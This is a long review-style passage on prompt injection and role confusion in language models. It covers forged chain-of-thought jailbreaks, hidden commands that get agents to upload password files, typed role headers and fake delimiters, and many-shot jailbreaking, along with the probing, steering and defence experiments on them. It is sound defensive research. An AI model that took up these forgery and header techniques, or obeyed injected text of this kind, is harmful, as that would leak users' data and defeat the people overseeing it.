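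### Forged reasoning

To test whether misread roles affect behaviour, Ye and colleagues designed an attack called CoT Forgery that exploits the reasoning role. Reasoning models learn in training to act on the conclusions they reach in their reasoning. A forgery is a paragraph that imitates this reasoning and concludes that the request is allowed. Another language model writes it from examples of the target's style, and the attacker appends it to the request. The researchers sent each attack once, without revising it.

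They tested the forgery on the 313 harmful requests of StrongREJECT, a standard jailbreak benchmark, and a language model judged whether each reply gave the harmful information. Without the forgery, six OpenAI models complied with 0% to 4% of the requests. With it, gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and o4-mini complied with more than 80%, and the three sizes of GPT-5 with between 17% and 52%. The average across the six models was about 60%. The attack also succeeded on models from other companies, at rates of 92% for GLM-4.6, 84% for Kimi-K2-Instruct and 74% for MiniMax-M2.

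The second test was a prompt injection. An agent had to summarise a Wikipedia page that contained a hidden command to upload a file of passwords, and the user's message warned the agent about malicious commands in the page. The command alone succeeded 26% of the time with gpt-oss-20b and at most 2% of the time with the other five models. It succeeded 56% to 70% of the time when it was followed by a forged justification.

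The probe results were consistent with this. Across 100 of these injections, the hidden command averaged 51% Userness and 33% Toolness, while the forged reasoning averaged 84% CoTness and 11% Toolness. So the command alone was a fairly weak imitation of a user, and the tool tag visibly affected its scores.

### Absurd arguments and plain rewording

Ye and colleagues tested whether forgeries succeed because they make a persuasive case. They replaced the justifications with absurd ones, which allowed the request because of, say, the user's clothes or the time of day. The absurd versions succeeded 60% of the time and the plausible ones 63%, so success evidently did not depend on how good the argument was. This would be expected if the models treated the argument as a conclusion they had already reached, but a model that deferred to anything resembling a policy statement would behave the same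 way.

The restyling test distinguishes between these explanations better. The researchers had a language model reword each forgery in ordinary prose, keeping the argument but removing the target model's characteristic phrasing and syntax. A model that deferred to policy statements should still have complied, but the average success rate fell from 61% to 10%, and it fell in every model. In gpt-oss-20b, the average CoTness of the injected text fell from 79% to 29%, and its Userness rose from 3% to 63%. The original forgeries had scored higher on CoTness than the model's genuine reasoning, which averaged 68%, perhaps because they exaggerated its mannerisms.

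Rewording a paragraph changes many things at once, so Ye and colleagues also changed one feature at a time.

| Change to the forgery | CoTness | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 61% |
| Replace "we" and "us" | 75% | 58% |
| Replace the most typical two-word phrase | 65% | 42% |
| Replace the five most typical phrases | 60% | 42% |
| Turn clipped fragments into full sentences | 42% | 26% |
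| Reword everything | 20% | 10% |

Sentence structure mattered most, but one common phrase accounted for 19 percentage points. The probe could respond to details as small as a space. In gpt-oss-20b's format, the first word of the reasoning has no space before it, so it is a different token from the same word in mid-sentence. Only the token without the space strongly raised CoTness.

The paper gives these figures as results for gpt-oss-20b, but the 61% and 10% match the averages over all six models, and gpt-oss-20b's success rate in the main experiment was above 80%. If the success rates are averages over six models and the CoTness values come from one, the rows still show which features of style matter, but they are weaker evidence that CoTness and success rate are correlated within a model.

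### Style and typed tags in newer models

Results on later models are more mixed. Illendula, Livingston and colleagues (2026), in *I Think, Therefore I Attack*, hid malicious tasks in a business document that an agent had to summarise. They wrote the tasks as ordinary user instructions, in the style of MiniMax-M2.5's reasoning, or in the style of GLM-5.2's, and tested each version with and without thinking tags typed around the text. The attacker wanted the agent either to open a remote connection to its own machine or to plant a backdoor in a code project. Each cell of the table gives the success rates for these two goals in that order, each from 50 runs.

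| Style of the injected text | MiniMax, with tags | MiniMax, no tags | GLM, with tags | GLM, no tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax's reasoning | 42%, 50% | 8%, 10% | 0%, 2% | 0%, 0% |
| GLM's reasoning | 20%, 14% | 6%, 2% | 16%, 0% | 2%, 0% |
| A user's instructions | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |

Style mattered, since the version written in the style of a user never worked. The agents also mentioned that version in their final reply in at least 82% of runs, but rarely mentioned text in the style of GLM's reasoning. But adding typed tags to text in MiniMax's own style made it about five times as effective. If the software converted these tags into the model's real markers, then real tags have more influence than the gardening chat suggests. If it left them as ordinary text, they were another cue that an attacker can forge.

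The comparison of styles is confounded because an injection in the target's own style also contained the target's own plan for the task, which may have helped. Illendula and colleagues got the reasoning-style texts by openly asking each model to do the tasks and copying its working. In a separate test, in which short forged thoughts asked for protected customer records, adding tags raised the success rate from 3.8% to 13.4% for GLM-5.3-Flash but made no clear difference for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next.

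### Predicting which attacks succeed

If misread roles explain these attacks, the probe's score should predict which attempts succeed. Ye and colleagues tested this on gpt-oss-20b with the 313 forgeries and their 313 reworded versions. They grouped the attempts by the CoTness of the injected text, measured before the model wrote anything. Attempts in the lowest group succeeded 9% of the time and those in the highest group 90%, and the success rate rose almost steadily in between.

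The curve is less informative than it looks because it mixes two sets of texts that differ in style. Suppose every original forgery had an 85% chance of success and every reworded one had a 10% chance, regardless of CoTness. The curve would still rise from 10% to 85%, because the originals have higher CoTness. Charles Ye, posting online as charlescye, accepted that CoTness did not predict success well within a single style and called the team's other experiment cleaner.

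That experiment used typed declarations of role because user messages have no uniform style to add or remove. Ye and colleagues kept one command fixed, to find and upload a file of passwords, and varied only the words around it. Of their 212 templates, 73 stated in plain text who was speaking, 42 copied the message headers of other models, 67 used variations on such headers, and 30 had no role signal. The researchers put the command, in randomly chosen templates, into ten Wikipedia pages and ran 1,000 attempts on gpt-oss-20b. They measured Userness only on the words of the command.

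Templates that attributed the command to the user were 24% of the total but made up all of the top 5% by Userness. The typed label changed how the model represented the words after it, even though the command and the real tool tag stayed the same. Attempts in the lowest Userness group succeeded 2% of the time, and those in the highest group succeeded 70% of the time. A token's position can also override a tag, as typed labels and writing style can. In the same model, position had more influence than the system tag on whether the probe classified a token as system text.

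This time Ye and colleagues also checked whether Userness predicted success among templates that declared the same role. They fitted a regression for the log-odds of success:

log-odds = −2.16 + 6.01 × Userness + 0.84 (if declared user) − 0.64 (if declared tool).

Templates that declare the assistant role are the baseline. For templates that attribute the command to the user, the formula gives a success rate of 47% at a Userness of 0.2 and 75% at 0.4. For templates that attribute it to a tool, the same increase in Userness raises the rate from 17% to 40%. The coefficient on Userness is more than four times its standard error, which accounts for repeated use of the same template.

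So Userness carried information that the declared role did not. Some of it may concern formatting, since a template that looks much like a real chat header could both raise Userness and make the command stand out from the page. The result comes from one command and one model, and it does not show whether the representation itself causes obedience. Mogford, in *role confusion sounding like the cause is indistinguishable*, reproduced the direction of the main results but could not determine the cause. *steering role confusion* reports that pushing activations towards Userness raised attack success more than random pushes did. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) adapted the probe for a different task, telling attacks from harmless text.

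### Perceiving a role or memorising an attack

According to Ye and colleagues, a model can resist an injection only through role perception (recognising that the command came from a tool) or attack memorisation (recognising a known kind of attack). Role perception should also stop new attacks, but memorisation fails once an attacker finds a new wording. They conclude that current defences work by memorisation.

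Several findings fit this view, including the gap between models' results on fixed benchmarks and their results against people who adapt their attacks. Forged reasoning was new when Ye and colleagues tried it, and it worked on models that resisted older jailbreaks. The team reported that by June 2026 the leading closed models mostly resisted it, apparently because they had learned to discount text that did not sound like their own reasoning.

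They consider this a poor defence. A model that cannot tell its own reasoning from a forgery has to give less weight to both. It may then stop acting on its own conclusions, and people who read its reasoning would learn less about why it acted. charlescye suspects that heavy training against attacks has already had this effect, but gives no measurements.

The template experiment is harder to explain if the model resists only by recognising dangerous commands. The command was the same in all 1,000 attempts, so such a model should have resisted about equally often in every template. But gpt-oss-20b nearly always ignored the command when Userness was low and usually obeyed it when Userness was high. The model might have recognised some of the templates as attacks, but it usually obeyed those with the highest Userness, which used the old trick of pretending to be the user. gpt-oss-20b seems to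 resist partly by registering who is speaking, but it relies on cues that an attacker can forge.

An agent can also resist an attack for reasons other than role perception or memorisation. It might refuse to upload passwords because doing so would be harmful whoever asked, because the user had warned it about malicious commands, or because uploading files has nothing to do with summarising a page. A model might also perceive a role correctly but fail to act on it. *Who is In Charge?* found that models noticed conflicts between system and user instructions but had no stable rule for preferring the system. Clearer role perception alone would not be enough to protect such a model.

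The hotel line would be a better test, because recommending a hotel is harmless and a model would do it for a real user. A researcher could put the line in real user tags and in tool tags, with familiar and unfamiliar attack wording, and record the line's Userness each time. If the model followed the user version but not the tool version under both wordings, it would be perceiving roles. If unfamiliar wording made the tool version succeed while Userness stayed the same, the earlier resistance would look like memorisation.

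So far, the evidence from inside models covers only a few of them. Ye and colleagues probed four open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and both their prediction results come from the smallest. Of the four, only gpt-oss-120b also took part in the agent test and resisted the plain command almost every time. The other models that resisted it were closed, so outside researchers cannot read their activations, and the claim about memorisation in those models is based only on their behaviour.

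## Does misreading the speaker cause obedience? Replication and steering tests

Ye and colleagues say role confusion causes attacks to succeed as well as predicting their success, but their data fit two accounts. On the causal account, a typed label or a familiar style makes the model represent a command as the user's, and this representation causes it to obey. On the bystander account, the label or style changes many things inside the model, including the role that the probe measures, and one of the other changes makes it obey. Mogford, a professional red-teamer, compares the probe in the bystander account to a thermometer, which can detect a fever but can't cure it.

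Suppose a researcher changes the model's internal reading of the hotel line from tool to user, without changing the text of the trail page. The Alder should then appear in more summaries if the causal account is right, and about as often as before if the bystander account is right. A defence that works by correcting the role reading would therefore help only if the causal account is right.

### Steering without changing the text

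Mogford reproduced the main results on gpt-oss-20b with one consumer graphics card, then tried to change CoTness without changing the text. The test used 16 harmful requests, each presented once with a forgery and once with a reworded version of that forgery. The forgeries succeeded on 12 requests and the reworded versions on four. A language model judged the replies, and Mogford checked 20 of them by hand and agreed with its judgment each time.

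Steering along the probe's reasoning direction changed the CoTness score but not the success rate. When steering brought both the forgeries and the reworded versions to a CoTness of about 93%, the forgeries still succeeded 75% of the time and the reworded versions 25%. The bystander account predicts that success rates can differ this much at the same CoTness.

Mogford then ran a positive control, steering along the difference between the activations of attacks that had worked and attacks that the model had refused. Steering the reworded texts towards compliance reduced their successes from four to three, when it should have increased them. Steering the forgeries towards refusal reduced theirs from 12 to 10. If the method has almost no effect even along a direction chosen to change compliance, its failure along the reasoning direction is weak evidence for the bystander conclusion. Mogford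 therefore withdrew that conclusion.

The control also has a weakness. The difference between successes and refusals may reflect a decision the model has already made, in which case steering along it would do nothing at any strength. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) describes one such direction, which cleanly separated attacks in held-out data but left the success rate at 30% when used for steering. So Mogford's steering may have been too weak, or the control direction may have been a poor choice. A direction that other experiments had already shown to change refusals would have been a better control.

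### Patching and its random control

Mogford next replaced whole activations. A forgery and its reworded version follow the same request, so they start at the same token and Mogford could swap their activations position by position. Copying the reworded version's activations at layers 8, 12 and 16 into the forgery's run cut the successes from 12 to 4, and the replies stayed coherent.

To test the role reading separately, Mogford swapped only the part of the activations in the probe's four-dimensional role subspace. This change was too small for a useful test, so Mogford enlarged it and compared it with an equally large change in four random dimensions. The two changes had similar effects (p = 0.6). A random change as large as the full swap stopped as many attacks as the full swap did (p = 1.0).

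The drop from 12 to four is therefore no evidence that role matters. When an attack gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse, any large disturbance may be enough to make the attack fail. Copying in the other direction, from the forgery into the reworded run, would be a stricter test, because random changes are unlikely to make a model comply.

Sixteen requests are also too few to reveal a moderate difference. If the role swap had stopped four attacks that the random swap did not, and the reverse had never happened, an exact paired test would still give p = 0.125.

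### Two clues for the bystander account

Mogford thinks two observations favour the bystander account but don't settle the matter. About 95% of the difference between the forgeries' activations and those of the reworded texts lies outside the role subspace, and CoTness stops predicting success once style is held fixed.

The 95% is weaker evidence than it seems. An activation in gpt-oss-20b has 2,880 dimensions, so a random four-dimensional subspace would contain on average 4/2,880, or 0.14%, of the squared length of any difference between activations. If Mogford's figure is also a share of squared length, the role subspace contains 5%, about 36 times as much as a random subspace would. Rewording changes the vocabulary and syntax of a whole paragraph, so most of the difference would lie outside the role subspace even if only the part inside it affected behaviour.

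The failure to predict success within one style has an innocent explanation too. charlescye, one of the paper's authors, suggests that CoTness has to vary a lot before its relationship with success becomes visible. Suppose the two have a correlation of r across the mixed collection, and the spread of CoTness within one style is a fraction u of its overall spread. If the underlying relationship is linear and the same throughout, the correlation within the style will be about

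r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

With r = 0.7 and u = 0.3, this gives 0.28, which is too small to distinguish from zero with 16 texts. But a relationship too weak to detect doesn't support the causal account either.

### The instrumental-variables reply

charlescye agreed with much of the replication. The directions that the probes find are "downstream measurements" of the model's role feature, not the vector that causes behaviour, and the team's own early steering results had looked good but were not robust. The paper's claim, on this reading, is only that role confusion causes injections to succeed. That could be true even if nobody knows which direction to push.

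To defend the claim without intervening on activations, charlescye used instrumental variables, a method from economics. Researchers use it when they cannot set a suspected cause directly but can set something that influences it. Suppose they send randomly chosen people a letter encouraging them to get a flu vaccine. The letter raises vaccination from 30% to 50% and lowers flu cases from 10% to 8%. Dividing the 2-point fall by the 20-point rise gives 0.1, so the vaccine lowered the risk of flu by 10 percentage points among people who got vaccinated because of the letter.

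The calculation works only if the letter affects flu through vaccination alone. If the letter also advised people to wash their hands, the calculation would count flu cases prevented by handwashing as prevented by the vaccine.

In the experiment with 212 templates, the wording around the fixed command corresponds to the letter, and the role that the model perceives, measured by Userness, corresponds to vaccination. The outcome is whether the agent uploads the password file. The researchers drew the templates at random, and the templates changed Userness, but it is unclear whether they also affected obedience in any other way.

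charlescye argues by elimination that they did not. Userness and success are correlated, so either perceived role causes success, success causes perceived role, or something else causes both. Success cannot be the cause, because the team measured Userness before the model wrote anything. A common cause would have to meet three conditions:

- It varies with the real role tags when the text is fixed, since the probe learned from such text.
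- Typed claims about the speaker can produce it.
- It influences compliance.

charlescye concludes that anything realistic that meets all three conditions is either role or a component of role.

The first condition is too strict. The template itself is a possible common cause, since it changes Userness and may also change obedience by a route that is unrelated to real tags and that the probe cannot detect. The templates with the highest Userness present the command as a complete user message, while one of the lowest-scoring templates puts it inside the arguments of a tool call. A model might ignore a command in a data field because it looks like a value to be stored, whoever the speaker is.

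In the paper's regression, the declared role still predicts success even with Userness in the formula. At a Userness of 0.3, the formula gives a success rate of 62% for templates that attribute the command to the user and 27% for those that attribute it to a tool. The coefficients for the two labels have p-values of 0.025 and 0.043. Either typed labels also affect obedience by a route other than Userness, or Userness is a noisy measure of perceived role and the label supplies some of what it misses, but the regression does not show which.

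Allowing "a component of role" also weakens the conclusion. In the comments on *A Mechanistic Explanation of Prompt Injection*, the team's post about the work, one reader argued that source and trust are separate properties that roles combine, and that models sometimes seem to trust tools more than users. If obedience depends on trust, charlescye can keep the argument by counting trust as part of role. But the model might then correctly identify a command as coming from a web page and still trust it.

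Related properties can be separable inside a model. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) examined models that gave wrong answers because they deferred to a cited source or agreed with a user. In GPT-OSS, Qwen3.5 and OLMo-3.1, removing a source direction reduced deference to sources more than agreement with users, and removing a user direction did the reverse. In GPT-OSS, removing the source direction slightly increased agreement with users. The experiment didn't test injected commands, but it is a reason to suspect that at least some models represent "user" and "authority" separately.

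### Pushing a command from tool to user

In August 2026, a team from CAMBRIA, a research programme that the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative supports, reported a more direct test. The team used the same model and upload task as the template experiment, with two versions of the page. A typed header attributed the command to the user in one version and to a tool in the other. The team recorded the model's activations on the command's words at layer 11 and subtracted the average for the tool version from the average for the user version.

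They added this vector to the command with the tool header, at increasing strengths, and measured Userness with a probe at layer 14. Adding a vector less than half as long as the activation brought Userness close to 100%. The attack success rate rose from near zero to nearly 80%. Subtracting the vector from the command with the user header lowered the success rate to near zero. They ran each setting 50 times and a control with a random vector 20 times.

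If 40 of 50 attacks succeeded at the strongest setting, the 95% confidence interval is 67% to 89%, so chance cannot explain the rise. Random damage is also unlikely to explain it, because the agent had to find a file and upload it over several steps. Damage could more easily explain the fall in success when steering in the other direction, since a disturbed agent may fail to finish the task. The same concern applies to Mogford's patching test, which measured only a fall.

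The experiment also answers part of the objection to the instrumental-variables argument. Steering left the text unchanged, including the header that named a tool. The rise therefore came from the change to the activations and did not require a user header in the text.

But the vector contains everything that differs, on average, between a command after a user header and the same command after a tool header. A user header may also mark the words after it as the start of a new turn, as an instruction or as something that needs a reply. Adding the vector restores all of these signals at once.

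Suppose the user header moves the command's activation by 3 units along a role direction and by 4 along a separate direction that means "carry this out". Steering with (3, 4) will raise both Userness and obedience, even if obedience depends only on the second number. To check whether it does, a researcher could remove the role probe's directions from the vector and steer with what remains. If success still reached 80% while Userness stayed low, the bystander account would be right that Userness rises alongside obedience without causing it. The researcher could also build the vector from neutral text inside real user and tool tags, with no command or typed header, and then apply it to an injected command.

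### Role directions in other models

Russinovich made a similar comparison while developing a defence that subtracts a direction from everything a tool returns. One direction, taken from a role probe, ran from tool to user. The other was the difference between runs in which the model followed an injection and runs in which it resisted. On gpt-oss-20b, the two directions overlapped substantially, and steering along the role direction alone changed the success rate. This supports the CAMBRIA result with a vector from a different source.

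Steering Qwen3-30B along the role direction had no effect, while steering along the behavioural direction at a matched strength changed the success rate. This null result is stronger evidence than Mogford's because the behavioural direction served as a working positive control. Userness did not predict success in this model either. On gpt-oss-20b, successful attacks had higher Userness than blocked ones at all 12 layers tested, but in 96% of samples the injected text still looked more like tool text than the legitimate record beside it did. An attack can therefore apparently succeed without the model fully mistaking the injected text for user text.

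In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) built a role direction differently, by comparing prompts that asked a model to carry out a command with prompts that asked it to summarise a note containing the same command. They then tried to block injections in AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for agents. The test used messages from a workplace chat program.

| Model | Study | Steering along the role direction | Steering along the behavioural direction |
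|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | Russinovich | Changed attack success | Changed attack success |
| Qwen3-30B | Russinovich | No effect | Changed attack success |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Yu and colleagues | Stayed near 34.6% | Fell from 34.6% to 21.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yu and colleagues | 32.5% to 31.6% | 32.5% to 19.5% |

The causal account may therefore hold for gpt-oss-20b but not for other models. Or the other models may represent the speaker along directions that the researchers missed. Yu and colleagues' method could also have hidden an effect. It reduced an activation's role value only if that value was above the average for harmless prompts, so it would have done little to injected commands with ordinary values.

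Another of their experiments illustrates how much information a direction can carry besides the property it is named after. They paired requests that needed a weather tool with requests that needed a calculator. In Qwen-2.5-7B, copying only the role coordinate from one request to the other at layers 18 to 22 changed the choice of tool in 82% to 98% of cases, while copying everything else changed it in 4% to 7%.

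But both requests were genuine instructions, so they did not differ in role. Either the role direction also carried information about which tool to use, or the edit activated a pathway that the model does not normally use. Yu and colleagues caution that sensitivity to such an edit does not show how the unedited model decides. The same caution applies to the CAMBRIA vector.

### Why forged reasoning is harder to test

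Nobody has reported a comparable steering result for forged reasoning. The CAMBRIA team's method needs two versions of a page that give the same words different roles. A typed header can change a command's role without changing its wording, but removing the style of forged reasoning means rewording it. Subtracting the average activation for the reworded text from the average for the forgeries therefore gives a vector that mixes any representation of "this is my reasoning" with differences in vocabulary, sentence length and tone.

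A vector made from real reasoning tags around fixed text would avoid that problem. The CAMBRIA team expected it to have little effect, because style has more influence than tags on whether gpt-oss-20b represents text as reasoning. They did not test this, and they may be wrong. A tag that normally has a weak effect could still give a useful direction, since researchers can scale up the vector as much as they like.

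Warnings have not settled the question either. In the comments on its post, the team reported adding a system prompt that told models to watch for spoofed reasoning. Forgeries still succeeded 96% of the time on gpt-oss-20b, while the rate fell from 97% to 92% on gpt-oss-120b and from 88% to 83% on o4-mini. The models often mentioned the warning in their reasoning but failed to recognise the forgery. The team takes this as evidence that the models misread the speaker. The bystander account could also explain it, if the forgery's style causes compliance in some other way that the warning does not block.

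Typed thinking tags may offer a cleaner contrast. Illendula and colleagues found that adding them made the same injected text about five times as effective on MiniMax-M2.5. Because the words inside the tags are identical, the difference between their activations with and without tags could serve as a reasoning vector. If adding that vector to an untagged forgery raised its success rate and adding random vectors did not, researchers would have the same kind of causal evidence for forged reasoning as for the user label. They would still have to find out what else the vector represented.

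## Fake delimiters and forged role markers

Typed thinking tags strengthened injections on MiniMax-M2.5, but it is unclear whether the model received them as real markers or as ordinary characters. The difference matters for any attack that fakes a boundary, whether by forging a role tag or by typing a line that marks the end of a web page.

### Real tags and typed copies

Before a model processes a text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens and replaces each one with its number in a fixed vocabulary. A few entries in the vocabulary are special tokens, reserved for role tags and other markers. In Llama 3's format, a user's message begins with a header, which is the ordinary word "user" between two special tokens, and ends with another special token.

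Suppose the token that opens a header is number 90,001, and an attacker types the characters that programmers use to write it. If the tokenizer accepts special tokens anywhere, it turns those characters into token 90,001, and the attacker gets a genuine tag. If it treats outside text as plain text, it splits the same characters into several ordinary tokens, such as a bracket, a bar and some pieces of words. Each token enters the first layer as its own list of numbers, called an embedding, so the model receives different input in the two cases.

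This sanitising keeps out the real special token but leaves the brackets, the line breaks and the word "user", which is the same token as in the real header. A stricter filter could delete the whole string, but the attacker could then misspell it, copy another model's tags or invent new ones. A filter that deleted everything resembling a boundary would also damage harmless pages about programming.

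*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help With Prompt Injection?* (Kind, 2025) discusses an example in which a user asks a model to summarize the text between two sets of backticks. The text praises owls, then continues with a typed assistant label and a finished summary, followed by a typed user label and a request for a poem about a panda. The model wrote the poem. The attacker had not touched the backticks, so the model followed a command that was still inside the boundary around the untrusted text. Kind points out that the software had information about where every token came from but no reliable way to pass it on to the model.

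Tags from other models' formats can also change how a model represents a command. Ye and colleagues tested 212 templates on gpt-oss-20b, some of which used headers from 14 other models. A copy of Llama 3's user header gave the command the fifth-highest Userness, and copies of two other chat formats ranked first and fourth. Llama 3's header contains special tokens for Llama 3, but gpt-oss-20b processes it as ordinary text. The model probably learned what such formats stand for from code and documentation in its training data.

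### Markers that a model learns from the prompt

A model can also learn a new marker from a single prompt. The evidence comes from many-shot jailbreaking, an attack that *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) credits to Anil and colleagues. The attacker fills a long prompt with examples of an assistant answering requests it should refuse, then adds a new request. The attack exploits in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its prompt without a change to its parameters.

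The discoverers found that the effect of n examples follows a power law:

−E[log P(harmful reply | n examples)] = C n⁻ᵅ + K.

The left side gets smaller as the harmful reply becomes more likely. C sets the starting level, α sets how quickly the model learns from further examples, and K is a floor. On a set of requests about deception, the share of harmful replies rose from 0.4% with one example to 73% with 205. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* reproduced the power law on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

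The researchers then changed the speaker markers in the examples. They swapped the user and assistant labels, translated them into another language, or replaced them with "Question" and "Answer". These changes altered C but had little effect on α. Suppose α is 0.5, K is 0 and the attacker wants the left side to fall to 1, a probability of about 37%. The attacker needs 64 examples if C is 8, but only 16 if C is 4. Changing the markers therefore changes how many examples the attacker needs, but the model learns from them at about the same rate. In these tests the unusual markers seemed to make the attack stronger, perhaps because safety training had rarely included them.

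The same team also recorded a model's activations at the real user and assistant tags in 1,000 conversations. To get a direction from user to assistant, they subtracted the average activation at the user tags from the average at the assistant tags. In 100 other conversations, they replaced the tags with unrelated words, such as "banana" for the user and "orange" for the assistant. At layer 27 of 60, they measured the cosine between this direction and the activation at each replacement word.

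Over the first few exchanges, the activations at "orange" came to align with the assistant end of the direction and those at "banana" with the user end. With the real tags, the alignment hardly changed over the conversation. The team also tried conversations that opened with an assistant message, which the model would rarely have seen in training. In these conversations, the representations of the two words started reversed and switched as the conversation went on.

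So a word with no connection to chat roles can come to be represented like a real tag. This evidence comes from decoding, and the team did not steer along the direction to see whether behaviour changed. They also measured the alignment on the marker words, not on the messages after them, and in conversations that were not attacks.

Turn-taking could explain part of the result. If the speakers alternate, the model can infer the next speaker from the previous message, whatever the marker is. A researcher could test this by letting one speaker send two messages in a row. If "banana" still aligned with the user the second time, the model would have learned what the word stands for.

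Researchers have studied model internals for two versions of this attack. For typed role headers, Ye and colleagues measured Userness, and the CAMBRIA team changed it by steering. For invented speaker names, the internal evidence is the alignment result. The evidence on fake delimiters that name no speaker, such as a typed end-of-prompt line, consists of success rates from Tensor Trust and the later competitions. The results for typed thinking tags on MiniMax-M2.5 and the GLM models are also success rates.

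### Shortcuts that replace roles

If typed copies work this well, the real tags may not contribute much. In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested what models learn when trained to tell system messages from user messages.

They first fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on data modelled on an existing defence against injection. In the test, the system message told the model to refuse certain requests, and an order to ignore that restriction appeared in either the user message or the system message. When the order was in the user message, the fine-tuned model refused 99.8% of the time, compared with 100% for the original model. When it was in the system message, the fine-tuned model refused 99.2% of the time, compared with 74% for the original. The defence had made the model less sensitive to role, which is what we would expect if the model had learned to react to the wording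 of the order. But a system message that contains both a rule and an order to ignore it is contradictory, so refusing is a reasonable response.

For their main experiment, Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 2,300 harmless examples. In each, the system message set a task and the user message could be read as either data or a request. For example, the task might be to classify a question as asking for a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical answer, and the user might ask what would happen if humans could live forever. The model should then reply "Hypothetical" instead of answering the question. Because the training included no attacks, the model could not do well by memorising them. The researchers then tested it on human-written attacks from Tensor Trust and Gandalf, two online games. The table shows the share of attacks that the model resisted.

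| Attacks | Before training | After training | After training with swapped examples added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf, summarisation | 10% | 90% | 94% |
| Gandalf, ignore instructions | 0% | 86% | 94% |
| Tensor Trust, extraction | 4% | 33% | 96% |
| Tensor Trust, hijacking | 4% | 33% | 72% |

After the first round of training, the model seemed to have learned something about roles. But a simple attack still worked: a request to check the grammar of the winning phrase, a task much like those in its training. When the researchers swapped the contents of the system and user messages in their validation examples, the model's replies stayed largely the same. It had learned to obey certain types of task wherever they appeared. The researchers then added swapped examples to the training data, with replies that followed whatever was in the system message. The last column shows the results after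 this change.

The improved model had another weakness. In a simplified attack, the system message told the model to check for a password and answer yes or no, while the user message was meant to make it begin with some other word. The attack failed every time when the system message opened with the password task. When Wang and colleagues put a few general sentences about being an AI assistant before the task, the model's success rate fell below 50%. In a similar test on the Gandalf attacks, putting the sentences after the task had a much smaller effect.

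The added sentences had a meaning of their own, so the researchers also tested distance separately. They first inserted empty tokens to move the task away from the start. They then left the text alone and changed only its position IDs, the numbers that represent where each token stands in the sequence. In both tests, the model increasingly failed to treat the task as an instruction as the distance grew. The second test is strong evidence that position itself caused the failure. The researchers measured the scores the model gave to possible next words, not its internal representation of roles.

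The genuine tags were present throughout these tests but did not prevent the failures. Wang and colleagues suspect that during initial training, models learn strong mechanisms for marking the first tokens of a text. Role tags are much rarer in that training, so the mechanisms for using them would be weaker.

### Early text and the system role

Ye and colleagues found a similar effect of position in the activations of gpt-oss-20b. Their measure, Systemness, is the probability that their role probe gives to the system role. They removed the tags from 200 conversations, scrambled the order of the turns, and inserted the model's standard system prompt, correctly tagged, at token position 100.

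The untagged chat at the beginning had a Systemness close to 100%, which then fell almost steadily with position. The real system prompt had a Systemness of about 5%, similar to the untagged text just before it. When the researchers put the system prompt at the start instead, its Systemness was high at first but dropped rapidly over the next tokens.

The researchers matched the positions of the different roles in the probe's training, so that training could not have taught the probe to associate early text with the system role. The association must come from the model, which makes sense because system messages normally come first. The system tag leaves some trace, but in these conversations it was too weak to restore the system reading.

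This result comes from one model and one system prompt, and Ye and colleagues note that training on system prompts varies a lot between models. A later token also has more text before it, so the experiment does not separate the effect of position from the effect of the amount of preceding text. Changing the position IDs, as Wang and colleagues did, and then reading the role probe would separate the two effects.

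Position does little to directly help an attacker who controls a web page imitate the system, because tool results come late in the context. It may help indirectly by making the later parts of a long system prompt look less like system text to the model, which would weaken the instructions that compete with an injected command.

### A gap in the numbering

Wang and colleagues tried two ways of making the real boundary clearer. In one, they trained the embeddings of the special tokens around each role name to make the tags more distinctive. This hardly helped. On Llama 3, resistance to Tensor Trust extractions rose from 33% to 35%, and resistance to hijacks fell from 33% to 32%.

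The other was to leave a gap in the position IDs between the system message and the user message. If the last system token is number 8 and the gap is 512, the first user token becomes number 521 instead of 9, and the numbering continues from there. An attacker cannot type a position ID, because the software assigns it. The gap also shifts every token of the user message, whereas a delimiter appears only at the edges.

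With the gap, Llama 3 resisted 62% of the extractions but only 37% of the hijacks, and its resistance to Gandalf's summarisation attacks fell from 90% to 85%. The gap raised Gemma-2-9b's resistance from 70% to 92% for extractions and from 37% to 50% for hijacks. Models trained with the gap still handled ordinary password checks correctly at least 96% of the time. The gap worked better than stronger delimiters, but at least half of the Tensor Trust hijacks still succeeded on each model.

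A model can also learn a shortcut from a gap in token numbering. If it learned that tokens numbered above 500 belong to the user, it would mistake the end of a 600-token system message for user text. To use the gap properly, it has to detect the jump in the numbers, not just their size.

### Writing the source into every token

In an ordinary model, the word "recommend" in the hotel line has the same embedding as "recommend" in the user's own message, so the model has to infer the source from context. Some researchers have changed the architecture so that the software, which has a record of each token's source, adds it to the token's embedding. This tests how much injections depend on the source being hard for the model to identify.

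*Instructional Segment Embedding* (2024) does this by addition. The software gives each token a level from 0 to 3 according to its source, and the model learns one vector for each level. A token x at level h then enters the first layer as

e = E_token[x] + E_segment[h].

*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) instead splits the embedding of every data token into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, so that (a, b) becomes (−b, a). Instruction tokens keep their usual embeddings. If the attacker's page contains a forged role tag, the software rotates that too, so even a perfect copy of an instruction marker enters the model as data.

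They fine-tuned six models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on about 52,000 ordinary instruction examples, none of them attacks. To compare marking every token with using real delimiters, they also trained the same models with special tokens around the instructions and the data, plus a prompt explaining which was which. The table gives attack success rates averaged over the six models. BIPIA and StruQ are collections of indirect injections, and Tensor Trust and RuLES test direct ones.

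| Benchmark | Special tokens and a prompt | Added vector | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text | 14.7% | 12.3% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, code | 15.3% | 14.6% | 8.8% |
| StruQ-ID | 45.6% | 46.2% | 28.1% |
| StruQ-OOD | 45.0% | 50.8% | 36.0% |
| Tensor Trust | 45.2% | 46.9% | 36.6% |
| RuLES | 72.1% | 75.3% | 72.1% |

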